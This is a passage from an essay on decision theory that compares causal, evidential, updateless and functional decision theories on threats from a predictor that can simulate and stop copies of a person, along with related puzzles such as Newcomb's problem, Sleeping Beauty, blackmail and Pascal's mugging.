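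Neal assumes that the predictor ends the simulation soon after the simulated person decides. If that person cares only about themselves, their choice doesn't affect anything they care about, so you should choose as if you were real. EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as usual.

But Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulated person not to care about the real one, since their thoughts are almost identical and neither can be sure which one they are. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent. If you care only about yourself, and not about anyone else, however similar, you have to explain why you care about yourself tomorrow, because who you are changes from minute to minute. And since every decision affects only the future, an egoist who cared only about their present self would have no reason to decide anything.

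An ordinary egoist can answer that you can care about your future self without caring about the original in the same way. Tomorrow you will remember what you are thinking now, and your thoughts then will follow from your thoughts today. If you are the copy, the original will only have very similar thoughts later, without remembering yours.

This answer doesn't undermine Neal's conclusion that CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates you, because the conclusion requires only a little sympathy for the real person. If you are equally likely to be real or simulated, CDT recommends one box as long as a simulated you would value the real person's money at more than a thousandth of what it would be worth to you if you were real. With full sympathy, the expected gain from taking one box is $499,500, which Cooper and colleagues also give. Under EDT,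 the gain is $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, because your choice is also evidence about what the other chooser does.

In Newcomb's problem, sympathy for the original gives the copy a reason to take one box, because doing so can make the original rich. In the conditional threat, sympathy for the original supports refusing to pay, because the copy's answer doesn't affect the original. Someone who cared only about the original should refuse even if they thought they might be the copy. If they were the original, they would keep their money, and if they were the copy, they would die without costing the original anything.

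Most people would fall somewhere between these positions. If you are the copy and refuse, the original will almost certainly refuse too, and will live on and keep all your money. If you think that outcome is half as good as surviving yourself, the most you should pay falls from $90,000 to $68,377. If you think it is 90% as good, as someone who agreed with Parfit might, the most you should pay falls to $20,567. You should still pay $1,000 in either case.

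Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts whatever most of them choose. Your best strategy is then to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%. This earns you eight cents more on average than always taking one box, because you occasionally take the extra $1,000 when most of the simulations have taken one box. Randomizing wouldn't help you against a predictor that threatened three copies, because whether it stopped each copy would depend only on that copy's answer. You would have a three in four chance of being one of the copies, and you should pay up to $96,838.

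### What can an honest predictor tell a copy?

An honest predictor can say only what is true for both the original and the copy. The usual version of Newcomb's problem breaks this rule if the predictor uses a simulation, because the predictor tells the simulated chooser that it has already filled the boxes or left them empty. In Elga's letter, by contrast, the Philosophy Defense Force apologizes for not addressing the reader by name and refers to Dup in the third person, so every sentence is true whoever is reading.

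Telling the copy "you are real", meaning that it is the original, would also be a lie. An honest predictor could say this only to the original, who could then safely refuse. Saying it would make the prediction less reliable, because the copy didn't hear it. The predictor would know only how you answer when you are afraid of being the copy.

You might also ask the predictor what your copy chose. If you are the copy, there is no answer yet, so a truthful predictor could answer only the original, and any answer would tell you that you were the original and therefore safe. Nesov noticed a related problem with Maxwell's god. If the god has read the prediction, Maxwell can ask what it was and do the opposite. An honest predictor therefore has to refuse such questions every time, whether it is talking to the original or the copy.

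Suppose instead that the predictor is honest with originals but tells copies whatever it likes. It can say "you are real" to both, so hearing it should still leave you thinking you have a one in two chance of being the copy. But you also no longer have a reason to believe that a copy that pays will live, because that promise matters only if you are the copy, and the predictor may lie to copies. If you think there is a 50% chance that it will keep the promise, you should pay up to $78,456, and if you think there is a 10% chance, up to $34,207. These are the same amounts as for a copy whose life is worth 50% or 10% of the original's. If you are sure that the predictor will break its promise, you should pay nothing, as with the unconditional threat.

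If the predictor lies to copies, there might be no original. Neal mentions this possibility for Newcomb's problem and says it would be a major concern in reality, but sets it aside. Here it would mean that everyone who hears the threat is a copy. You should then pay up to $99,000 if you trust the predictor to let you live, but you would have little reason to trust a predictor that made up the original.

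## What do the main decision theories advise when refusing creates your double?

In the indistinguishable-copy threat, unlike in the predictive-copy threat, the copy exists only if the original refuses, and the predictor stops the copy no matter what it answers.

A copy in exactly your position will almost certainly answer as you did, and the calculations below treat this as certain unless you randomize. If you pay, the original paid, so the predictor made no copy and you are the original. If you refuse, there are two of you, and you could be either. Your answer is therefore evidence about whether you are the original or the copy.

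### CDT, EDT and UDT

If you care only about your own future, whether you are the original or the copy, causal decision theory (CDT) advises you to refuse to pay even $1. If you are the original, refusing saves you money and does you no harm. If you are the copy, the predictor will stop the simulation whatever you say. If you expect to refuse, you should think there is a one in two chance that you are the copy and will be stopped within minutes, but CDT still advises refusing because paying wouldn't prevent this.

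Under EDT, you compare how you would expect your life to go after each answer. If you pay an amount c, you are certainly the original, and your life is worth u(W − c). If you refuse, you have a one in two chance of being the original, so your life is worth 4.605/2, or 2.303. You should pay up to $90,000, as in the coin threat. The amount rises if refusing creates more copies:

| Copies the predictor makes and stops | Chance that you are the original if you refuse | Most you should pay under EDT |
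|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $90,000 |
| 9 | 1/10 | $98,415 |
| 99 | 1/100 | $98,953 |

Under UDT, you compare a policy of paying with a policy of refusing, but the theory has no rule for combining the lives of the original and any copies. If you count only the original, refusing is worth 4.605 and you should pay nothing. The total view gives the same advice, since the copy's few minutes add about 0. On the average view, refusing is worth half as much, 2.303, so you should pay up to $90,000 to prevent one copy, or up to $98,415 to prevent nine.

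What you care about matters more than which of the three theories you follow, although the theories seem to disagree. Suppose a causal decision theorist takes the average view. If they are the original, refusing will halve the average, and if they are the copy, their answer makes no difference. So they should pay up to $90,000 too.

| What you care about | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original | $0 | $0 | $0 |
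| The total for all your copies | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The average for all your copies | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Only yourself, whoever you are | $0 | $90,000 | No single answer |

Partial concern for the copy works as it did in the later-copy threat. If you give the copy 1% as much weight as yourself, and count its end as a reason not to create it, you should again pay up to $4,501 under CDT. The chance that you are the copy doesn't lower this amount, since a copy that pays loses nothing it could have kept.

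### The game with two buttons

In the game from *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, each player gets a dollar more for pressing "sim", so CDT recommends it. EDT recommends "not sim", because pressing "sim" creates 1,000 copies and lowers the average payment from $9 to about $2. A commenter added up everyone's payoffs and found that the total was more than 200 times larger with "sim".

Another commenter worried that the reasoning is circular, because which button is better depends on how likely you are to be a simulation, which depends on which button you press. A reply explained that EDT's method avoids this and always finishes. You assume that you press "sim" and work out what to expect, then do the same for "not sim" and compare the results.

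CDT runs into difficulty if, as some readers suggested, the incentives for copies are reversed so that copies do better by pressing "not sim". Someone who expected to press "sim" would then conclude that they were probably a copy and should press "not sim", but someone who expected to press "not sim" would know that they were the original and should press "sim".

The threat becomes unstable in the same way if the predictor promises that a copy that pays will go on living. If you expect to refuse, you might be a copy, and paying $1,000 could save your life. But once you expect to pay, you must be the original and can safely refuse. CDT advises refusing occasionally, using a random device that might give your copy a different result. With the benchmark curve, you should refuse about once in 457 times. Your chance of being a copy is then about 1 in 458, the risk of death at which $1,000 becomes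 worth paying. This calculation weights each possibility by the expected number of people in it, the same method that gives heads a probability of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

In the Evil Genie Puzzle, who else exists depends on a genie's prediction of your wish. You can wish for a perfect life or wish to be pelted with eggs. If the genie predicted that you would wish for the perfect life, there are also many duplicates of you who face the same choice and will fare badly. You seem bound to regret either wish. If you choose the eggs, you know that you were the original and could have had the perfect life, and if you choose the perfect life, you are almost certainly one of the duplicates.

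In the indistinguishable-copy threat, only paying leads to this kind of regret. Once you have paid, you know that you were the original and could have kept your money. If you refuse and turn out to be the copy, you will be frightened but won't wish you had answered differently, because no answer would have helped you.

### Armstrong's linked decisions

UDT has no single answer for people who care only about themselves because, before the copying, "myself" doesn't refer to one in particular of the two people who will hear the threat. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) proposed a way to make such decisions without assigning a probability to being either person.

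He argued that the usual ways of justifying a credence fail when people are copied. If you test a credence by how often it turns out to be right, the result depends on whether you count each person who guesses or each experiment. You can't infer the right credence from behaviour either, because in the Sleeping Beauty problem, someone who follows EDT and gives heads a probability of 1/2 generally makes the same choices as someone who follows CDT and gives it 1/3.

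Armstrong therefore uses only facts that all the copies can agree on, such as the odds of the coin, what each copy wants, and the fact that they will all make the same choice. In one of his examples, a machine creates one Beauty if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, in identical rooms. Each Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and if there are two Beauties, either both buy one or neither does.

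Let x be the price of the coupon in pounds. If Beauty cares about the total, buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, so she should buy at any price below 67 pence. If she cares about the average, buying is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, so she should pay no more than 50 pence. She acts as if tails had a probability of 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, but the difference comes entirely from what she values.

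It is harder to say what a selfish Beauty should do. Some readers of the two-button game objected that identical people can't have different goals. Armstrong answers that they can if their goals contain a word like "my". Two nationalists may both believe in "my country right or wrong" and still want different things because they live in different countries.

He distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. If there are two Beauties, both kinds care only about themselves. They differ when there is only one:

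- A *psychologically selfish* Beauty values the life of whichever Beauty exists, since that person is psychologically identical to her.
- A *physically selfish* Beauty gives no value to a world in which someone exactly like her exists but she doesn't.

You can apply this to the threat if you give equal weight to being the original and being the copy. Refusing is then worth u(W)/2 for either kind of selfish person, because one of the two people lives. If you are psychologically selfish, paying is worth u(W − c), because the only person who exists survives. If you are physically selfish, paying is worth u(W − c)/2, because you might have been the copy, and then you would never exist.

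| What you care about | Most you should pay for the coupon | Most you should pay to escape the threat |
|---|---|---|
| The total | 67 pence | $0 |
| The average | 50 pence | $90,000 |
| Yourself, if you are psychologically selfish | 50 pence | $90,000 |
| Yourself, if you are physically selfish | 67 pence | $0 |

The amounts for selfish people in the last column depend on how much weight you give the original and the copy, because the predictor spares one and stops the other. Armstrong's example doesn't need such an assumption, since his two Beauties get the same result after tails. Armstrong also doubted that people can sensibly reason as if they didn't know whether they exist. He concluded that selfishness isn't a stable concept. The threat supports this conclusion, since two people who both want only to look after themselves can have amounts that differ by $90,000 because they feel differently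 about never having existed.

The average view has a similar weakness, because its advice depends on whom you include in the average. Armstrong showed that if Beauty averages over a large population instead of only her copies, the most she should pay for the coupon rises from 50 pence to almost 67 pence. In the threat, if you include eight friends whose lives are each worth as much as yours, the most you should pay rises from $90,000 to $98,415, although the predictor's actions don't affect them.

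*Reply to Stuart on anthropics*, a forum post, challenges an earlier version of Armstrong's averaging. You wake with no memory, and a stranger says your parents flipped a coin to decide whether to have one child or ten. You can have a piece of chocolate, or ask for a cake you will get only if you are an only child. Under averaging, you should ask for the cake if it is worth more than two pieces of chocolate. But if the coin was a quantum coin and both outcomes occurred, there are 11 children in your position and only one can get the cake, so it seems the cake should have to be worth more than 11 pieces of chocolate. Adding up all the children's treats gives the same answer.

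Wei Dai replied that our intuitions seem to favour averaging for people who are close together and adding for people who are far apart, for example in different universes. If you followed these intuitions when threatened, you might pay up to $90,000 if the predictor's computer was in the next room but nothing if it was in another galaxy, even though the distance makes no difference to the copy.

Armstrong also has to explain why one copy should consider what another will choose. He defines a *linking* as a restriction on which combinations of choices two people can make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both people believe it. For identical people, the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming. The belief that they will choose differently is not, because they will reason from it in the same way and choose alike. Armstrong recommends accepting self-confirming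 linkings with anyone who would do the same, and then choosing what is best given the linking.

A causal decision theorist can object that this is just EDT. Armstrong agrees that a linking might seem to assume EDT, but replies that even causal decision theorists would want other people, including their own future copies, to behave this way. Selfish people could treat it as a deal that benefits them all. That argument is weak in the indistinguishable-copy threat, because the copy's answer affects nobody, so the copy has nothing to offer the original. And if the original pays, there is no copy to make a deal with.

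### Can CDT allow for being a simulation?

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, takes the same view of Newcomb's problem as Aaronson and Neal and shares their assumption that a simulated chooser would care about the real one's winnings.

The post also applies the idea that you might be the simulation to a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor flips a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If the predictor makes its prediction on heads by simulating the request, you might be in the simulation, and agreeing to pay would cause the original to receive the million. If you think you are equally likely to be the original or the simulation, agreeing gains $499,950 on average, even though paying seems to gain you nothing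 once you know that the coin landed tails.

One commenter doubted that this was still CDT. Another compared not knowing whether you are simulated to knowing you descend from a famous person but not whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild. Ordinary uncertainty of this kind doesn't prevent you from choosing the act with the best effects.

This argument doesn't help against the indistinguishable-copy threat. The predictor makes the copy after the original has answered, so even a copy that cared about the original couldn't help them.

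Cooper and colleagues asked more generally whether CDT can match the policy you would have chosen in advance if you adopt suitable beliefs about who you might be. Under CDT, a policy is acceptable if someone who expected to follow it would have no reason to change their mind. They proved that you can always choose beliefs that make the best advance policy acceptable, as long as the other people's probability of each act is a smooth (differentiable) function of yours.

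Their proof works because CDT, combined with these beliefs, accepts exactly those policies that you couldn't improve by shifting slightly towards any act. The best policy always passes this test, but so can much worse ones. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. The police wake Theodora twice, without letting her remember the first time, and she has to stay silent both times to count as cooperating. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

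1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can explain this dependence by supposing that each time Theodora wakes, she simulates Dorothea three times, does what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. If Dorothea gives each the same credence, CDT accepts three policies:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected utility |
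|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. CDT accepts the worst policy because, to a first approximation, a small shift in either direction makes no difference. Dorothea would still need some other way to choose among the three policies.

The result also fails if the other people's behaviour can change abruptly. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem in which CDT rejects the best advance policy whatever reasonable beliefs you hold. They count your beliefs as reasonable if you give some credence to being each exact copy of you that might exist, and none to situations that can't arise.

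The paper evaluates every outcome with one utility function shared by everyone whose choices depend on yours. This covers people who care only about the original, the total or the average, and for them CDT and UDT already agree about the threat. But a self-interested original and a self-interested copy have different utility functions, and changing their beliefs about who they are won't make them want the same outcome.

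### Does EDT pay only to avoid bad news?

An old complaint about EDT is that it recommends acts that are merely good news, even when they do no good. To see whether this is fair here, suppose that 1,000 people face the indistinguishable-copy threat:

| | Everyone pays $1,000 | Everyone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| People who hear the demand | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| People the predictor stops | 0 | 1,000 |
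| People alive afterwards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wealth of each survivor | $99,000 | $100,000 |

A defender of EDT can point out that everyone who pays survives, while half of those who refuse die within minutes. In Newcomb's problem, such a comparison strongly supports taking one box, because the two-boxers would have been richer if they had been one-boxers. But here the same number of people survive whether they pay or refuse, and the survivors are richer if they refused. The survival rate falls only because refusing adds 1,000 people to the group, and none of the people the predictor stops would have lived longer if everyone had paid.

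EDT's advice can also depend on details that affect neither the original's prospects nor how long the copy lives. Suppose the predictor announces that it paints the walls of its simulated rooms blue, and your walls are white. You then know that you are the original, and EDT recommends paying nothing. If the predictor instead leaves the simulated walls white, EDT recommends paying up to $90,000.

*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, another forum post, applies similar reasoning to good news. It suggests that we might have reason to build many simulations with pleasant afterlives, because doing so should make us more confident that we live in one ourselves. A commenter imagined someone who will be fired tomorrow unless a 1 in 1,000 quantum event occurs. They could make millions of simulations of themselves in which the event occurs, and then expect to keep their job. But the person who built the simulations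 would still have a 99.9% chance of being fired.

The complaint isn't completely fair, because refusing the predictor really does create someone who will soon be stopped, whereas destroying the evidence for global warming leaves the climate as it was. But EDT recommends paying $90,000 even if you care only about yourself, and you can't save yourself by paying.

EDT also gives different advice earlier in the day. At breakfast, you know that you are the original, because the copy will remember breakfast without having lived through it. If you care only about yourself and learn that the threat is coming, EDT recommends spending up to $1,000 on a device that will stop you from paying. If you have no such device, EDT recommends paying once the conversation starts.

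*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers a similar conflict in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Before she sleeps, she can take a bet that wins slightly more than $15 on heads and loses slightly less than $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses slightly less than $20 on heads and wins slightly more than $5 on tails. If Beauty follows EDT and gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes, every bet looks favourable to her, but if she takes them all, she loses about $5 however the coin lands.

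The post answers that Beauty could avoid the loss by committing in advance to take only the first bet. If she hasn't committed, she should choose among her current options using her current beliefs. This position is consistent, and it would allow you to pay the predictor despite what you wanted at breakfast. But paying is harder to defend than Beauty's later bet, because her bet wins money if the coin landed tails, while paying doesn't improve the life of the original or the copy.

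### Does CDT abandon your double?

Critics of CDT can make the opposite complaint. If you follow CDT and care only about yourself, you will predictably refuse, and the predictor will simulate someone exactly like you and then stop the simulation. That person will also have refused, knowing they might be about to die.

But this complaint is about selfishness, since a causal decision theorist who thinks it is bad to create such short-lived people can pay to prevent it. Refusing also doesn't make the copy worse off, since the copy would not have existed if the original had paid.

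The complaint is much stronger if the copy exists whatever you say. Suppose the predictor has already made the copy, neither of you can tell who is the original, and the predictor will stop each of you if the other refuses to pay $1,000. If you care only about yourself, CDT still recommends refusing, because your money can save only the other person. You both reason this way, so the predictor stops you both. EDT recommends paying up to $99,000, because your payment is very strong evidence that your double will pay too. Armstrong's theory gives the same advice, and this time his argument about a deal works, since you both live if you both pay.

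Causal decision theorists who saw this case coming would regret their own theory. Committing to pay before the copying would cause both later people to pay, and the original would survive. So CDT recommends binding yourself in advance to pay, even if it costs almost everything you own.

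## Should you refuse because it is a threat?

In the calculations so far, you had already met the predictor and only had to decide how to answer. But the predictor wants your money, and before it says anything, it can predict whether you will pay. If it threatens only people who will pay, you may be hearing the threat because you are one of them.

### Blackmail by a program

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost you and her $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless you send her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop it. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she predicts that you will pay. You receive her blackmail letter. Should you pay?

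CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so they send letters to people who follow these theories but never to people who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* (FDT), a close relative of UDT. Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees it and leaves you alone. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after you get the letter.

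The case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), where the victim is a computer program that trades shares. A researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the program $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out. But when you are choosing beforehand what kind of program to build, CDT recommends one that refuses.

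Suppose the researcher copied the program's code before the program had thought about blackmail. CDT no longer recommends committing to refuse, because nothing the program does now can affect the earlier copy. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT program might even pay $49 million to avoid being turned into a refuser, because it predicts that the researcher will release the virus anyway, and refusing would then cost $50 million more than paying. You would be in this position if the predictor had scanned your brain last year. CDT would not recommend committing to refuse now, but FDT would still recommend refusing, because the scan contains the same decision procedure you are using now.

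### How rarely must the predictor threaten refusers?

Refusing can be the better policy even if the predictor sometimes threatens a refuser by mistake. Let P be the chance that it threatens you if you are someone who pays, and R the chance if you are someone who refuses. Paying $1,000 costs 0.01005 on the benchmark curve. Let L be the utility you lose if you refuse and the predictor carries out its threat. A policy of paying costs P × 0.01005 on average and a policy of refusing costs R × L, so refusing is better when

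R / P < 0.01005 / L

| Threat | L | Refusing is the better policy if the predictor threatens refusers less than |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2.303 | 0.44% as often as payers |
| Later-copy, average view | 2.303 | 0.44% as often |
| Later-copy, 1% weight | 0.046 | 22% as often |
| Later-copy, 0.1% weight | 0.0046 | 218% as often |
| Later-copy, no weight | 0 | Refuse however often it threatens you |

For the coin threat, L is the average loss over heads and tails. If the predictor threatens every payer and mistakes one refuser in 100 for a payer, you should be someone who pays to escape the coin. But you should be someone who refuses the later-copy threat if you give the copy 1% of the weight you give yourself. If the predictor mistakes only one refuser in 1,000, you should be someone who refuses both.

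Yudkowsky and Soares make the same calculation in dollars. If the blackmailer wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay, refusing loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 it costs to pay. If she is wrong about 0.11% of them, refusing loses $1,100, and FDT recommends paying. The second figure appears as 0.011% in the paper, which must be a slip. Larger demands make refusal easier to justify. In Soares and Fallenstein's case, refusing is better if the researcher attacks refusers less than two-thirds as often as payers.

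You might also meet a predictor with different motives. *Counterfactual Mugging*, a forum post, describes a predictor called Omega who asks you for $100 if a coin lands tails, and gives you $10,000 on heads if you are someone who would pay on tails. Readers of the post invented a rival, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. One commenter calculated that you should commit to paying Omega only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below 9/29, or about 31%. The commenter used a payment of $1,000, and with a payment of $100 the threshold is about 33%.

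A predictor that threatened only refusers would have a similar effect. Suppose one predictor in 200 does this, and the other 199 threaten only payers. Refusers then receive threats about 0.5% as often as payers, which is just enough to make paying the better policy for the coin threat.

### When threats are cheap

Blackmailers avoid people who would refuse, because carrying out a threat usually leaves the blackmailer worse off. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from July 2026, gives the example of criminals who encrypt a company's data and demand money to unlock it. If the company refuses, the criminals have wasted a hack and attracted the police, so they have a reason to choose companies that will pay.

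The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's case gains $1,000 if her victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. If the predictor also demands $1,000, but can copy you, run the copy for an hour and stop it for $1, it makes a profit on average whenever there is more than a 1 in 1,001 chance that you will pay. It doesn't have to predict anyone's answer. If it threatened everybody and only 1% of people paid, it would collect an average of $10 per person and spend 99 cents per person on copies of those who refused.

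A policy of refusing wouldn't protect you from a predictor like this. It would threaten you as often as it threatens anyone else, so R / P would be 1, and you should pay if you would lose more than 0.01005 from the threat. The same is true of a blackmailer who is too careless or too angry to predict you. FDT recommends refusing only if whoever threatens you can simulate you well and acts on the result, though a commenter on the forum post *Iran and FDT* complained that people often describe it as a rule never to give in to threats.

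The predictor might also threaten refusers to build a reputation. Everyone knows that it tells the truth, so it doesn't have to prove that it will carry out its threats. But if it were known for threatening refusers as often as payers, people would have no reason to become refusers. Stopping one refuser's copy costs $1, and the example might persuade several other people to pay $1,000 each.

Refusers could refuse to pay even a predictor that threatens everyone. If enough people did this, the predictor would foresee that its reputation would earn nothing and might not build it. But a single refuser among millions of payers can't make the threats unprofitable. That person's refusal contributes to a boycott, but it no longer keeps them from being threatened.

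### Is it rational to refuse once the letter has arrived?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, asks you in *On Functional Decision Theory* to imagine that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not perfect, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may get fewer blackmail letters, but "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for you, because you already have one.

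The tiny demand makes this example especially hard for FDT. If the predictor asked for only $1 to call off the coin flip, refusing would be the better policy only if the predictor threatened refusers less than once for every 230,000 times it threatened payers. With a less accurate predictor, FDT would agree with Schwarz. But his objection also applies when the predictor is accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing, because he thinks that once you have the letter, it doesn't matter how likely you were to receive it.

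MacAskill (2019) makes the objection with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and you are the last person in the universe. FDT recommends taking the left box. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that if you know exactly what each act will lead to, you should choose the act with the best result.

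Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, replied in the comments that a decision problem should specify how people end up in it. Nearly everyone who would take the left box finds it empty and saves $100, and you are considering the one exception in a trillion trillion. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests that critics judge that exceptional case while defenders judge the whole policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which is correct.

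MacAskill thinks paying a blackmailer may be the right act, even though the right kind of person to be is one who refuses. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) that theories of rational decision are about which choices are sensible, and that which dispositions are useful to have is a separate question. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, posted a few days later, accepts this distinction but tries to preserve the practical advice. It recommends committing now to do whatever you would have wanted to commit to before any future threat. Refusing would then be a way of staying loyal to your earlier self, even if it was irrational at the time.

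But the predictor cares only about what you will do. If you admire refusers but believe that paying is the right act once the threat arrives, it will foresee that you will pay. You benefit from being a refuser only if you really would refuse, and according to the commitment post, we don't know whether people could do this when their lives were at stake.

Schwarz suggests that you could also become someone who refuses by changing what you care about. A proud person who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer can refuse under ordinary CDT. In the later-copy threat, if you care 1% as much about the copy as about yourself, you only need to be willing to pay about $3,500 to avoid the humiliation of giving in. In the coin threat, you would need to be willing to pay almost $90,000.

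Some defenders of FDT argue instead that you should refuse because you might be the predictor's model of you rather than the person it is thinking of threatening. When a reader sent Schwarz a version of this argument, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real one. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, another forum post, urges supporters of FDT to say openly that they believe they might be inside a predictor's computation, since their advice makes much more sense if they do.

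If the models are conscious, as in the predictor's threats, you might be one, but then refusing is dangerous. Suppose the predictor tests people by threatening their copies. It stops the copies that refuse, lets the others live, and threatens an original only if the copy paid. If its predictions are perfect, an original who would refuse never hears from it, so anyone who hears the demand and refuses must be a copy and will die. If you care only about yourself, whether you are the original or a copy, EDT recommends paying up to $99,000. If you care only about the original, you should refuse, because a copy that refuses saves the original $1,000.

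### Threatening more copies

A predictor that can make one copy for $1 can make 50 copies for $50. In the later-copy threat, suppose you give each copy 1% of your own weight, count its end as a reason not to create it, and add up the harms. The most you should pay to prevent N copies is then the amount c for which

u(W − c) = u(W) − N × 0.046

| Copies the predictor will make and stop | Most you should pay at 1% weight each | Most you should pay on the average view |
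|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,501 | $90,000 |
| 10 | $36,904 | $98,480 |
| 50 | $90,000 | $98,906 |
| 100 | $99,000 | $98,953 |
| 200 | $99,990 | $98,977 |

Fifty copies are as bad as the coin threat, and 100 are as bad as certain death. With 200, you should be willing to live on $10, which the benchmark curve rates as far below death as your present life is above it. On the average view, you can never lose more than the value of one full life, so you should never pay more than $99,000. But this limit doesn't help much, because you should already pay $90,000 when the threat involves a single copy.

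Your neighbour who doesn't care about copies would refuse to pay even $1, however many the predictor planned to make. A predictor that knew this would gain nothing by threatening your neighbour and would threaten you instead. You could resist by becoming a known refuser, but the more copies the predictor threatens to make, the worse it is for you if it threatens you by mistake. With 1,000 copies, refusing is the better policy only if the predictor threatens refusers less than about 0.02% as often as it threatens payers. The cost of the simulations gives you some protection. At $1 a copy, a predictor that demands $1,000 and threatens to make 1,000 copies needs to be at least 50% sure that you will pay.

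### Pascal's mugging

The puzzle *Pascal's mugging* raises the same problem without a trustworthy predictor. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a version by Bostrom. A mugger asks how likely you think he is to keep a promise, and you answer one in a quadrillion. He then asks for $20 today and promises you 100 quadrillion dollars tomorrow. If every dollar is worth the same to you, his promise is worth $100 on average, so you should hand over the $20. If you had given a lower probability, he could have promised more.

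A mugger could exploit your concern for copies by threatening enough of them. Suppose a stranger claims to be the predictor, and you think there is a one in a billion chance that this is true. If you give each copy 1% of the weight you give yourself, the stranger can make it worth paying $1,000 by threatening about 218 million copies, and could just as easily name a larger number.

You could put an upper limit on how much anything can matter. If all the copies together could never matter more than your own life, avoiding the stranger's threat would be worth less than a twentieth of a cent. But once the predictor had threatened enough copies to reach the limit, you would have no reason to pay even a cent to save a million more from torture. Another question in the notes is how to choose the limit. An immortal being that reached its limit of pleasure would have no reason to do anything else,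 and might starve to death.

Hanson suggested lowering the probability instead, an approach often called a *leverage penalty*. Very few people can decide what happens to a quadrillion others, so you should doubt that you are one of them. If the chance that you can affect X people is 1/X, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But according to the notes, you would also have to start out believing that humanity has less than a one in a billion chance of doing anything about global warming, because any solution would affect so many future people. The penalty also seems too strong for copies, since someone who can simulate one person can simulate a thousand by running the computer for longer.

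You might instead treat every probability at or below some threshold as 0, but a friend could exploit this. In the notes' example, your threshold is 1 in 20, and the friend offers to roll a 20-sided die, pay you a penny if it shows 1 to 19, and take everything you own if it shows 20. You would accept, because your rule treats the chance of losing as 0. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because your friend can use a die with more sides.

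You could also defeat the mugger by lowering the probability you assign to his promise faster than the stakes rise, but he could then make many small requests. You might refuse to pay $20 for one huge promise and yet pay a penny 2,000 times for smaller promises that add up to the same amount.

A leverage penalty and a probability threshold work only while you doubt the threat. If you know that the predictor tells the truth and can make 1,000 copies of you, only a limit on how much copies matter or a willingness to refuse can stop the price from rising.

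### What makes it a threat?

Refusing to pay protects you from blackmail, but you would die if you followed the same policy in a case called Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict your behaviour will take you to the city only if you will pay him $1,000 when you get there. Once you are safe, you gain nothing by paying, but FDT recommends it because the driver would have left you in the desert if you were someone who wouldn't pay. People who pay the driver are better off for having met him, while people who pay a blackmailer would have been better off if she had never heard of them. This difference is a natural way to tell an offer from a threat.

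By this test, you can't tell from the predictor's words alone which one it is making. Suppose it was already going to make a copy of you for an experiment and stop it after an hour, and it offers to cancel for $1,000. It chose you without considering whether you would pay, so refusing wouldn't have made you less likely to hear from it. If you give the copy 1% of your own weight, you should accept. If the predictor planned the copy only because it foresaw that you would pay to prevent it, you would have done better as someone who refuses. Another commenter on *Iran and FDT* similarly distinguished pure blackmail from a real conflict of interests, arguing that people who never concede anything can miss trades that would benefit both sides.

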